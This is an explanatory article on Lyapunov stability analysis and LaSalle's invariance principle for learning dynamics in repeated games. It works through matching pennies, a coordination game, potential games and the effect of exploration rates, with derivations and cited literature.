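# Lyapunov stability analysis of learning dynamics in repeated games: what it proves and what it cannot show

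## What does it mean for learning in a repeated game to be stable?

Lyapunov stability analysis is a way to prove that a system settles down over time, without having to solve the equations that describe it. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed it in his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion, and engineers adopted it during the Cold War for aerospace guidance systems. The method involves finding a quantity that can only fall as time passes, much as friction can only drain energy from a pendulum. Game theorists apply it to several players who play the same game repeatedly, each adjusting to the payoffs they receive.

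An equilibrium in game theory is a situation that no player wants to leave, but players may not reach it. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes a classroom game in which each student writes down a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone writes 0. Real students average around 30, so anyone who reasons all the way to 0 loses. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the numbers drift down towards 0. This drift is a learning process, but not every learning process reaches an equilibrium. Learning agents that set prices or place bids may converge, cycle or behave chaotically, according to the survey *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025).

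### Two games

The stage game is the game the players play in every round. It specifies the players, a finite list of actions for each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions, and payoffs are then expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one strategy per player) from which no player gains by deviating alone. It is strict if any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

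In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player gets +1 and the second gets −1; if they differ, the signs swap. Whatever the coins show, one player would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players showing heads with probability 1/2. Let x be the first player's probability of heads and y the second's. On average, heads earns the first player 2y − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2y. At y = 1/2 both are zero, so the first player could move to any other x without changing their expected payoff. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) ask what would motivate a player to hold the exact mix that makes the opponent indifferent, without access to the opponent's payoffs.

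The other game is a coordination game. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is then 2/3 from either action (2 × 1/3 for A and 1 × 2/3 for B), which is less than each player gets in either strict equilibrium.

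### Two meanings of "repeated game"

Much of the literature on learning uses "repeated game" to mean only that memoryless players play the same stage game repeatedly. Each player holds a mixed strategy and adjusts it between rounds. Past play shapes the current probabilities, but the strategy has no rule such as "if my opponent showed heads last time, show tails". These players are usually also myopic, meaning that they ignore how their current action will affect what others do in later rounds.

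Economists often use "repeated game" to mean one in which strategies react to past rounds, as tit-for-tat does by copying the opponent's last move. Learning then adjusts a whole plan of reactions, which grows quickly with the length of memory. In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) count m²ⁿ possible histories for two players with m actions each and a memory of n rounds, and a player needs a separate distribution for each history. In matching pennies, a player has one probability to learn without memory, four with one round of memory, and sixteen with two. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024), by the same researchers, studies a player who reacts to the opponent's previous action against one with no memory. Memory changes the dynamics enough to need its own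 analysis, and the standard forms of the learning rules below all describe memoryless players.

### How payoffs become a learning rule

A learning dynamic is a rule for how strategies change in response to payoffs. The replicator dynamic is the one that appears most often in stability proofs. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) derive it from few assumptions in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*.

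Start with a score sᵢ for each of a player's actions. The score grows at the rate of the payoff vᵢ that action i would currently earn against the others' strategies:

ṡᵢ = vᵢ

(the dot means rate of change over time). So the score is the payoff that the action would have accumulated so far. Next, a softmax turns scores into probabilities:

xᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Only differences between scores matter here. An action whose score leads another's by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and no action's probability ever reaches zero. Now take logarithms, which gives ln xᵢ = sᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and differentiate. The left side becomes ẋᵢ/xᵢ. The right side becomes vᵢ minus the average payoff of the player's current mix. Multiplying through by xᵢ gives the replicator dynamic:

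ẋᵢ = xᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ)

An action gains probability when it earns more than the player's average and loses it when it earns less. In matching pennies the equation reduces to

ẋ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1), ẏ = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

and in the coordination game, with x and y now the probabilities of A, to

ẋ = x(1 − x)(3y − 1), ẏ = y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

Actual agents play in discrete rounds, and the round-by-round version of the rule is called exponential or multiplicative weights. An agent may also see only the payoff of the action it took. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe the usual correction, which is to divide that payoff by the probability of the action, so that rarely played actions get a larger update when played. The differential equation then describes the average motion of the noisy process.

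The rule is appealing partly because it guarantees a bound on regret, the gap between what a player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. In continuous time, *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) bounds regret by the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 0.69 for two actions, however long play goes on. Low regret does not imply stability, because the strategies may keep moving forever, as they do in matching pennies.

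Best-response dynamics are blunter. The player's strategy heads straight for a best reply to what the opponent is doing now:

ẋ ∈ BR(y) − x

Here BR(y) is the set of best replies to y. The formula uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because a tie between best replies allows several possible directions. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), for almost all starting points such ties last no time and do not affect the trajectory.

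Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the older relative in discrete rounds. Each player takes the opponent's average past play as a forecast and best-replies to it. If bₖ is the average of the opponent's first k actions and aₖ₊₁ is the next one, the belief moves by

bₖ₊₁ = bₖ + (aₖ₊₁ − bₖ)/(k + 1).

Each update changes the beliefs less as evidence accumulates, and in the limit of small steps the beliefs follow the best-response dynamics, up to a rescaling of time.

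Smooth Q-learning adds exploration. Its agents keep a fading average of each action's payoffs and choose by softmax, and Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, write the continuous version as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ [vᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ − T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

where T is the exploration rate. The new term lifts actions that have become rare, since the logarithm of a small probability is very negative. Setting T = 0 recovers the replicator dynamic. With T above zero, the dynamic comes to rest in the interior (where every action has positive probability) only at a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, a profile in which each player's probabilities are a softmax of the payoffs divided by T. In matching pennies the QRE is one half each at every T. In the coordination game it moves: at T = 1 there is a single QRE, with both players choosing A about 80%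 of the time.

### The vocabulary of stability

The state of a learning process is all the current information needed to work out what happens next. For the replicator dynamic in a two-action game, the state is the pair (x, y), a point in a square. In fictitious play, it is the players' beliefs together with the round number, and "convergence" means that the beliefs converge. In matching pennies, for example, the beliefs approach one half each while the players keep switching between heads and tails. In higher-order learning, the state also includes internal variables such as forecasts. A trajectory is the path that the state follows from a given start.

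A rest point is a state at which the learning equations produce no change. Textbooks on dynamical systems call this an equilibrium, but it is not the same as a Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but so is every corner of the square, including the one where the first player always chooses A, the second always chooses B, and both get nothing. The corners are rest points because each action's growth is proportional to its current probability, so an action with probability zero stays at zero.

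A rest point is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close. More exactly, for every region around the point, however small, there is a possibly smaller region around it such that trajectories starting in the second region never leave the first. The bottom of a frictionless bowl is stable in this sense, because a marble nudged gently from it rolls forever but never climbs far. The equilibrium of matching pennies is also stable under the replicator dynamic, because the strategies circle it in closed loops and a small disturbance produces a small loop.

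An equilibrium is attracting if every trajectory that starts near enough converges to it, whatever route the trajectory takes. It is asymptotically stable if it is both attracting and Lyapunov stable, like the resting point of a marble in a bowl with friction. Both strict equilibria of the coordination game are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. These equilibria are at corners of the strategy space, so "near" covers only starting points within that space.

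These properties are local, meaning they hold for starts within some distance of the point, which may be tiny. Asymptotic stability is global if every trajectory converges to the point. Under the replicator dynamic and smooth Q-learning, no rest point can strictly meet that standard, because each corner is a rest point and a trajectory starting there never moves. In theorems about these rules, "global" therefore tends to mean "from every interior start". Leonardos and colleagues prove global convergence in this sense to the QRE for a class of games that includes matching pennies, provided that every player explores. In matching pennies, the point (1/2, 1/2), which the replicator dynamic only circles, becomes asymptotically stable once T is positive.

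The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning converges to it. Think of a watershed, with a ridge that decides which valley the rain ends up in. For the coordination game one can draw the ridge exactly. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating gives the curve

x + y + √(xy) = 1,

which joins the two corners of miscoordination and passes through the mixed equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3). Interior starts above the curve lead to (A, A), and starts below it lead to (B, B). The basin of (A, A) covers about 74% of the square. Swap in best-response dynamics, with the same payoffs and the same strict equilibria, and the ridge moves: the basin of (B, B) shrinks from about 26% of the square to a sixth. So a claim about stability always concerns a game together with a learning rule.

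### Resting, attracting and staying close

If both players of the coordination game start at the mixed equilibrium, where each plays A with probability 1/3, neither changes strategy. If both probabilities start at 0.34 instead, A earns 0.68 and B earns 0.66, so both players shift towards A. This widens the gap in payoffs, and they finish at (A, A). If both start at 0.32, they finish at (B, B). After a disturbance, play returns to the mixed equilibrium only if it starts exactly on the ridge between these two outcomes.

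The Nash condition misses this because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. Stability depends on what happens when all the players respond to one another's changes, and at the mixed equilibrium each response prompts the next. Under the replicator dynamic, however, a Lyapunov stable point must be a Nash equilibrium, which Mertikopoulos and Sandholm list as a known property.

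A point can attract every trajectory without being Lyapunov stable. Suppose the state is an angle θ on a circle, moving at speed θ̇ = 1 − cos θ. The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else. A state that starts just behind θ = 0 approaches it directly, while one that starts just past it must first travel around the circle. Every trajectory converges to θ = 0, so the point is attracting, but it is not Lyapunov stable because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it reach the far side of the circle. This matters for learning agents because they act on noisy estimates of their payoffs, which keep giving the state small pushes, and each push past θ = 0 would send it around the whole circle again.

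Sometimes no single point is asymptotically stable but a whole set is, meaning that trajectories that start near the set stay near it and converge to it. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) gives an example, the minority game, in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. If one of three players always picks left and another always picks right, the third is in the majority either way. Any mix of left and right is then equally good for the third player, so the equilibria form a continuous line. No point on this line is asymptotically stable, because the neighbouring points on the line are also rest points. But the set of all equilibria in which at most one player randomises is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

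A stable set can also be a loop that play follows indefinitely. Some researchers call any stable set an attractor, while *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses the word only for a stable set that contains no smaller one.

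## How does a Lyapunov function prove stability, and what does LaSalle's principle add?

In the coordination game, one can integrate the replicator equations and draw the ridge between the two basins exactly. Few games allow this. Lyapunov's direct method avoids the integration. One picks a function V that assigns a number to every state, and checks whether that number can ever rise. If the state z moves with velocity f(z), then by the chain rule V changes along the trajectory at the rate

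dV/dt = ∇V(z) · f(z)

where ∇V(z) lists the slopes of V in each direction. The right-hand side depends only on where the state is now, so its sign can be checked at every state without knowing a single trajectory.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Let z* be a rest point. Suppose V is continuously differentiable near z*, equals zero at z*, and is positive at every other nearby state. If dV/dt is never positive near z*, then z* is Lyapunov stable. If dV/dt is negative at every nearby state except z*, then V is a strict Lyapunov function and z* is asymptotically stable.

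The reason is easier to see if V is pictured as the height of a landscape with z* at the bottom of a hollow. The level sets of V, on which V is constant, are the contour lines. On the rim of any small disc around z*, V is positive, and because the rim is closed and bounded, V has a lowest value m there. V is below m at z* and, because V is continuous, throughout some smaller disc around z*. If a trajectory starts in the smaller disc, V would have to rise to at least m for it to cross the rim of the larger one. V cannot rise along a trajectory, so the trajectory stays inside the larger disc forever, which is what Lyapunov stability means.

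If V is strict, it keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the part of the disc where V is at least L. That region is closed and bounded and does not contain z*, so V would fall at a rate of at least some k > 0 throughout it and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and since z* is the only nearby state where V is zero, the trajectory converges to z*.

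The same reasoning gives an estimate of the basin of attraction. Bichler and colleagues state as a corollary that if the set where V ≤ c is bounded, and V falls everywhere in it except at z*, then the whole set lies in the basin. A larger c gives a better estimate until the set includes another state where V does not fall.

The theorem gives no method for finding V. Converse theorems guarantee that a strict V exists for an asymptotically stable rest point of a smooth system, but writing one down can be hard. In matching pennies, the obvious candidate is the squared distance from (1/2, 1/2). Under the replicator dynamic, this distance rises at some states, such as (0.6, 0.8), and falls at others, such as (0.8, 0.6), so it can't be used to prove stability.

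### When V stops falling for a moment

A pendulum with friction comes to rest, but Lyapunov's theorem, with the pendulum's energy as V, proves only that a small swing stays small. Friction drains energy at a rate proportional to the square of the speed. At the top of each swing the speed is zero, so the energy stops falling for an instant, and V is therefore not a strict Lyapunov function. The pendulum cannot stay at the top of a swing, however, because gravity pulls it back down and friction starts draining energy again.

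This reasoning took decades to become a theorem. According to Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, Lyapunov's 1892 memoir appeared in French in 1907, in a translation he revised. In a 1964 talk, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, the American mathematician Joseph LaSalle recalled that the method had lain dormant for half a century before Soviet researchers rediscovered it in the 1940s. Evgeny Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii announced a special case of the pendulum argument in 1952. Krasovskii published the general result, usually called LaSalle's invariance principle, in 1959, and LaSalle found it independently and published it in 1960.

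The principle concerns a set K of states and has these conditions:

- The velocity depends only on the state, so the equation has the form ż = f(z), with no separate dependence on time.
- Each start in K has exactly one trajectory, and the state after any fixed time depends continuously on the start.
- K is compact (closed and bounded) and invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in K stay in K.
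- V is differentiable on K, and dV/dt is never positive there.

Let E be the set of states in K where dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E. Then the distance to M tends to zero along every trajectory that starts in K.

LaSalle originally also assumed that the system has a rest point at the origin and that f has continuous derivatives. In *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle*, Cohen and Rouhling (2017) dropped both assumptions, which the theorem doesn't need, and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step.

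The proof uses the limit points of a trajectory, which are the states it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Because K is compact, limit points exist and the trajectory approaches the set of them. V never increases along the trajectory and is bounded below on K, so it converges to some value c. By continuity, V equals c at every limit point.

It remains to show that the set of limit points is invariant. Let p be a limit point. The trajectory comes arbitrarily close to p at arbitrarily late times. It then stays close to the trajectory starting at p for any fixed length of time, because nearby starts lead to nearby states and the velocity depends only on the state. So every state on the trajectory from p is also a limit point. Since V equals c at every limit point, V is constant along this trajectory and dV/dt = 0 there. The limit points therefore form an invariant set inside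 E, so they all lie in M.

Unlike Lyapunov's theorem, the principle does not require V to be positive or to have its minimum at the equilibrium, but its conclusion is weaker. M may be a single point, a line of rest points or a family of loops, and a trajectory that approaches M need not converge to any point in it. In *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (1966), LaSalle points out that V = 0 also meets the conditions but gives no information, since E is then the whole space. Convergence to M also does not establish Lyapunov stability. When M is a single point, Lyapunov's theorem usually establishes stability with the same V.

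### Matching pennies with two, one or no explorers

Matching pennies under smooth Q-learning needs both theorems. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads, and let T₁ and T₂ be their exploration rates. With two actions each, the learning equations reduce to

ẋ = x(1 − x) [2(2y − 1) − T₁ ln(x/(1 − x))]

ẏ = y(1 − y) [−2(2x − 1) − T₂ ln(y/(1 − y))].

For V, take the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from a target mix p to a current mix q is Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). With (1/2, 1/2) as the target for each player, the sum over both players is

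V = −½ ln(4x(1 − x)) − ½ ln(4y(1 − y)).

This is zero when both players mix evenly and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as either probability approaches 0 or 1.

The slope of V in the x direction is (x − ½)/(x(1 − x)). Multiplying it by ẋ cancels the factor x(1 − x) and leaves

4(x − ½)(y − ½) − T₁(x − ½) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The same steps for y give

−4(x − ½)(y − ½) − T₂(y − ½) ln(y/(1 − y)).

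When the two are added, the payoff terms cancel, because whatever one player wins the other loses. Only exploration is left:

dV/dt = −T₁(x − ½) ln(x/(1 − x)) − T₂(y − ½) ln(y/(1 − y)).

Leonardos and colleagues prove an identity of this form for a much wider class of zero-sum games. The factors x − ½ and ln(x/(1 − x)) always have the same sign, so neither player's term can be positive. For example, at x = 0.8 with T₁ = 0.5, the first player's term is −0.5 × 0.3 × ln 4 ≈ −0.208.

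If nobody explores, dV/dt is zero everywhere, so V is constant along each trajectory and the trajectories follow its contour lines. Play that starts at (0.8, 0.5), where V is about 0.223, passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and then returns to its starting point. Lyapunov's theorem shows that the equilibrium is stable, and on this contour both probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8. But play that starts away from the equilibrium never converges to it, because V would have to fall. LaSalle's principle doesn't narrow down where play ends up, since E contains every state.

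If both players explore, dV/dt is negative at every interior state except (1/2, 1/2). V is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, which proves that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable without LaSalle's principle.

Now let only the first player explore, with T₁ > 0 and T₂ = 0. V stops falling wherever x = ½, whatever y is, so E is a whole line and Lyapunov's theorem gives only stability. To apply LaSalle's principle, take K to be the set where V is at most its starting value. This set is compact and lies inside the square, and no trajectory can leave it because V never rises. The remaining task is to find which trajectories can stay on the line x = ½. On that line the logarithm is zero and the first player's equation becomes

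ẋ = y − ½.

At (0.5, 0.8), for instance, x increases at a rate of 0.3, so play crosses the line and V starts falling again. A trajectory can stay on the line only if y = 0.5. So M is the single point (0.5, 0.5), and play converges to it from every interior starting point.

The second player's strategy converges even though that player never explores. Whenever y differs from ½, one of the first player's actions pays more than the other, which pushes x away from ½. Once x differs from ½, the first player's exploration reduces V. The line x = ½ corresponds to the top of the pendulum's swing.

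Leonardos and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations of an asymmetric version of matching pennies, where at equilibrium one player chooses heads a third of the time and the other two thirds. Play cycled when neither player explored and converged even when only one did. But when that player's exploration rate was high, the other player could drop one action entirely at the rest point.

One exploring player is not always enough to make play converge. Suppose two separate pairs play matching pennies, and only the two players in the first pair explore. The sum V of all four players' KL divergences never rises, and it stops falling only when the exploring pair is at (1/2, 1/2). The other pair can be anywhere and keeps circling, so M is a set of loops, and the four players' joint strategy approaches M without ever settling at a point. Partial exploration can also be insufficient when the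 players are connected. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven players, each trying to match the next player and mismatch the previous one, with fixed opponents at the two ends. When only the first three players explored, the fourth and sixth ended up with different strategies in different runs. When everyone explored, all runs led to the same QRE.

Researchers still use LaSalle's argument to finish proofs for new learning rules. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) add a filter to the replicator dynamic, which keeps a processed record of past payoffs alongside each action's score. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the filter consists of two fading sums of past payoffs. Their V has one term for the scores and one for the filter's internal state, but only the filter term contributes to the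 guaranteed decline in V, so V might stop falling before the scores reach equilibrium. LaSalle's argument rules this out near an isolated equilibrium, because the filter can stay at rest only if payoffs stay at their equilibrium values, which forces the strategies and scores to be at equilibrium too. The proof covers isolated interior equilibria of contractive games, in which a shift of play towards some actions never raises their payoffs relative to the actions it leaves. The result is only local because the proof uses a linear approximation of the dynamic near the equilibrium.

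### The edge of the strategy space

The full square of strategies is compact and invariant, but a smaller K can be more useful because the square has rest points on its edge. Under the replicator dynamic, interior rest points are exactly the interior Nash equilibria, as Abdelraouf and colleagues note, but a rest point on the edge need not be a Nash equilibrium. If V is finite and smooth on the whole square, dV/dt is zero at every rest point on the edge, so all of them belong to M. LaSalle's principle then cannot rule out that play converges to one of them.

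A single player is enough to show this. Suppose action A always pays 1 more than action B, and let x be the probability of A. The replicator dynamic is ẋ = x(1 − x). A natural choice is V = 1 − x, the probability of the worse action, which gives

dV/dt = −x(1 − x).

V never rises, but it stops falling at x = 1 and x = 0. LaSalle's principle on the interval from 0 to 1 therefore shows only that x approaches the set {0, 1}, and at x = 0 the player plays the worse action forever.

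Now try V = −ln x, the KL divergence from "always play A" to the current mix. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −(1 − x)

which is zero only at x = 1. At x = 0, V is infinite. A trajectory that starts at x = 0.01 has V of about 4.6, and since V cannot rise, x can never drop below 0.01. The states from 0.01 to 1 form a compact invariant set that leaves out the bad rest point, so x must converge to 1. The same argument works from every start above zero, each with its own compact set.

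A V of this kind keeps play away from points where V is infinite. The KL divergence is infinite only where a player gives zero probability to an action that the target uses. In matching pennies the target uses every action, so play cannot reach any part of the square's boundary. When the target is a corner, as in the one-player example, V is finite at that corner and play can get there.

A barrier cannot help with a learning rule that reaches the edge of the set of valid probabilities. Under projected gradient ascent, each player steps towards higher payoffs and, if the step leads outside this set, moves to the nearest point in it. An action's probability can therefore reach zero in finite time. Bichler and colleagues use extensions of Lyapunov's theory for projected systems to handle this.

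### Jumps, clocks and Barbălat's lemma

In the coordination game, best-response dynamics do not depend continuously on the starting point. If both players start just above the mixed equilibrium at 1/3, they head straight for A, and after one unit of time each plays A with probability of about 0.75. If they start just below it, that probability is about 0.12. This gap does not shrink as the two starting points get closer. Under the replicator dynamic, trajectories that start this close together take a long time to separate. Systems with discontinuous motion generally lack continuous dependence, according to *Lasalle's Invariance Theorem for Nonsmooth Lagrangian Dynamical Systems*, which recovers it in most cases for one class of mechanical systems. For a learning rule with jumps, one has to prove continuous dependence or find another argument.

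The ban on explicit time dependence matters even when everything is smooth. LaSalle's counterexample in his 1964 talk is a weight on a spring whose friction grows exponentially:

ẍ + (2 + eᵗ)ẋ + x = 0

Here x is the weight's position. The energy falls whenever the weight moves, so if LaSalle's principle applied, the weight would return to x = 0. But x = 1 + e⁻ᵗ is a solution. The friction grows so fast that the weight approaches x = 1, where the spring is still stretched.

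Learning agents run into the opposite problem when they reduce their exploration over time, as they often do. Suppose both players of matching pennies use T = e⁻ᵗ. V keeps falling unless play is exactly at the equilibrium, but the formula for dV/dt implies that it never falls faster than 2T times its current value. Since the integral of T over all time is only 1, V stays above e⁻², or about 13.5%, of its starting value. Exploration therefore fades too quickly to bring play to equilibrium. From (0.8, 0.5), play ends up circling on a loop where the probability of heads ranges at least from 0.38 to 0.62.

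For equations that depend on time, a common substitute for LaSalle's principle is a lemma that the Romanian mathematician Ioan Barbălat published in 1959. *Variations on Barbălat's Lemma* (Farkas and Wegner, 2014) states that if a function f of time is uniformly continuous and its integral from 0 to t approaches a finite limit as t grows, then f(t) tends to zero. A bounded slope guarantees uniform continuity, which rules out ever-narrower spikes of a fixed height. If f kept returning to some fixed nonzero height, each return would therefore change the integral by at least a fixed amount, and the integral could not converge.

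To use the lemma with a Lyapunov function, let f be the rate at which V falls. The integral of f is the total fall in V, which is finite if V cannot go below zero. If f is also uniformly continuous, it must tend to zero. In an example that Farkas and Wegner take from control theory, two quantities e and θ follow

ė = −e + θω(t), θ̇ = −eω(t)

where ω is a bounded, continuous signal. With V = e² + θ², the cross terms cancel and dV/dt = −2e². The lemma shows that e tends to zero, but the argument establishes only that θ stays bounded. If ω is zero throughout, θ never moves at all.

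The lemma can prove convergence in matching pennies if the exploration rates vary but never drop below some floor, say 0.1. V then falls at least as fast as it would with both rates fixed at 0.1. This lower bound on the rate of fall has a finite integral and a bounded slope, so it tends to zero, which can happen only if play approaches (1/2, 1/2). With T = e⁻ᵗ, there is no floor, and the lemma still shows that dV/dt tends to zero, but only because T does, and play keeps circling.

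Barbălat's lemma concerns one function of time along one trajectory, so it can prove convergence to a point that is not stable. An example is the point θ = 0 when a state moves around a circle at speed θ̇ = 1 − cos θ. The integral of the speed over time is the angle covered, which is less than a full turn, and the speed has a bounded derivative. The lemma therefore implies that the speed tends to zero. Since the speed is zero only at θ = 0, the state approaches that point from every start.

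## Which function works when the players' interests agree?

In the coordination game, both players always receive the same payoff. If x and y are their probabilities of choosing A, its expected value is

u = 2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

A player who shifts towards the better-paying action raises u for both players, so learning should increase u. A Lyapunov function has to fall, so we can use V = 2 − u, the shortfall from the best possible payoff, which falls whenever u rises. Game theorists usually work with the rising function directly.

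### Potential games

This also works when players' payoffs differ, provided that a single function φ of their actions tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player alone switches actions. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced games with such a function, called potential games, in 1996. In an exact potential game, φ changes by the same amount as the switching player's payoff. In an ordinal potential game, the two changes need only have the same sign.

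According to *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (Sandholm, 2000), a game has an exact potential if and only if each player's payoff is a common payoff plus a term that the player's own action cannot affect. So the players must agree about which deviations are improvements, but they can disagree about which outcomes are best. Suppose each player of the coordination game also received 3 whenever the other chose B. Then (B, B) would give each player 4 and (A, A) would still give each 2, but the potential and the learning equations would not change. Congestion games, in which drivers choose routes and the delay on each road depends on how many use it, also have exact potentials, although every driver would prefer the others not to drive.

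Matching pennies has no potential of either kind. At each of the four combinations of actions, one player gains 2 by switching, and four such switches lead back to the start. A potential would have to increase with every switch and still return to its original value, which is impossible.

### Why the potential rises

Let Φ be the expected value of φ when players use mixed strategies. In an exact potential game, the slope of Φ with respect to the probability of action i equals that action's payoff vᵢ, up to a constant that is the same for all of the player's actions. The constant cancels because a player's probabilities always sum to 1, so

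dΦ/dt = Σ vᵢẋᵢ

where the sum runs over all actions of all players. Sandholm calls a learning rule positively correlated if this sum is positive whenever the strategies are moving. (His players form large populations, and xᵢ is the share of a population that chooses action i, but the calculation is the same.) Under any such rule Φ keeps rising until the motion stops, which rules out cycles and chaos.

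The replicator dynamic and the best-response dynamics both satisfy the condition. Under the replicator dynamic, each player adds Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)² to the rate at which u rises, where v̄ is the player's average payoff. This sum is the variance of payoffs across the player's current mix. Under best-response dynamics, each player adds the gap between the best available payoff and the average one. If both players of the coordination game choose A half the time, u rises at a rate of 0.125 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) point out in *Stable Games and their Dynamics* that contractive games have no single function that works for all such rules, and each learning rule needs its own.

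The expected value of an ordinal potential is not always a Lyapunov function for the replicator dynamic. In the coordination game, one ordinal potential equals 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere, since this function falls whenever one player leaves either equilibrium. But if both players start by playing each action with probability 1/2, the replicator dynamic takes them towards (A, A), and the expected value of this function falls at first. Bournez and Cohen (2018) state in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* that an expected ordinal potential always works as a Lyapunov function for this dynamic. Their proof assumes that the sign condition carries over from definite actions to mixed strategies, which is false in this game.

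### Five rest points

For the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, the general formula becomes

du/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(3x − 1)².

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero at only five states, all of them rest points. The set M in LaSalle's principle therefore consists of these five points. The limit points of a trajectory form a connected set, so the trajectory cannot alternate between separate points forever and must converge to one of the five, although the principle does not determine which.

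| Rest point (x, y) | u | Nash equilibrium? | Starts that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | yes, strict | a region of the square |
| (0, 0) | 1 | yes, strict | a region of the square |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | yes, mixed | the ridge between the two regions |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | no | only the corner itself |

No interior start can lead to either corner of miscoordination, because u is lower there than at any interior point and cannot fall. In other games a bad corner may have a higher potential than some interior starts, but growth rates can then be used to exclude it. Near (1, 0), the second player almost always chooses B against an opponent who almost always chooses A, and would earn about 2 more from A. The probability y therefore grows exponentially, at a rate of about 2, and cannot tend to zero. Bournez and Cohen use this argument to show that under the replicator dynamic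 no rest point is stable unless it is a Nash equilibrium. Sandholm instead assumes noncomplacency, which requires every rest point of the learning rule to be a Nash equilibrium. The replicator dynamic fails this condition because the bad corners are rest points but not Nash equilibria.

The mixed equilibrium takes more work, because it is a Nash equilibrium and meets the first-order conditions for a maximum of u without being one. Rewriting u as

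u = 2/3 + 3(x − 1/3)(y − 1/3)

shows that it is a saddle. If both probabilities start above 1/3, u is above 2/3 and play can never return to the saddle. It also cannot cross to the region where both are below 1/3, since it would have to pass through states with u at or below 2/3. So play goes to (A, A), and if both start below 1/3 it goes to (B, B). If one starts above and the other below, the potential alone leaves all three equilibria possible.

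A second function, the difference between the two players' KL divergences from the mixed equilibrium, settles these cases. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) shows that in games like this one the difference stays constant along every trajectory. It is zero at the saddle, so a trajectory can end there only if the difference was zero from the start. The difference is zero on the diagonal x = y, where play moves away from the saddle, and on the ridge between the two basins, where play moves towards the saddle.

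Few games have such a constant, but the conclusion holds more widely. Panageas and Piliouras prove that, in congestion games with linear delays and networks of coordination games, the set of starting points from which the replicator dynamic converges to linearly unstable rest points has zero volume. A randomly chosen starting point therefore almost surely does not lead to one. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) similarly proves that best-response dynamics almost never converge to a mixed equilibrium in regular potential games. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games* (Swenson and Poor, 2019) studies players who respond to their beliefs with some randomness. It proves that play ends near a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all potential games with two actions per player.

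### When play approaches a line of equilibria

The proof that play converges to a single point, and not just to a set, relies on the five rest points being isolated. If equilibria form a continuum, the potential shows only that the distance between play and the continuum shrinks. Play might keep drifting along it, and Panageas and Piliouras note that even the players' total payoff might then have no limit.

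The three-player minority game, where the less crowded side wins, has a line of equilibria in which one player always picks left, another always picks right, and the third picks left with any probability. Suppose the first player picks left with probability 0.98, the second always picks right, and the third picks left half the time. Left is then slightly better for the third player, whose probability of picking left starts to rise under the replicator dynamic. But the first player's probability of picking right shrinks exponentially, and so does the third player's advantage from picking left. As a result, the third player's probability of picking left rises by only about 0.01 in total.

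Panageas and Piliouras prove that the replicator dynamic converges to a point in both of their classes of games. They use the potential to show that play gets close to the continuum of equilibria, and a second Lyapunov function around each equilibrium to show that play does not drift along the continuum.

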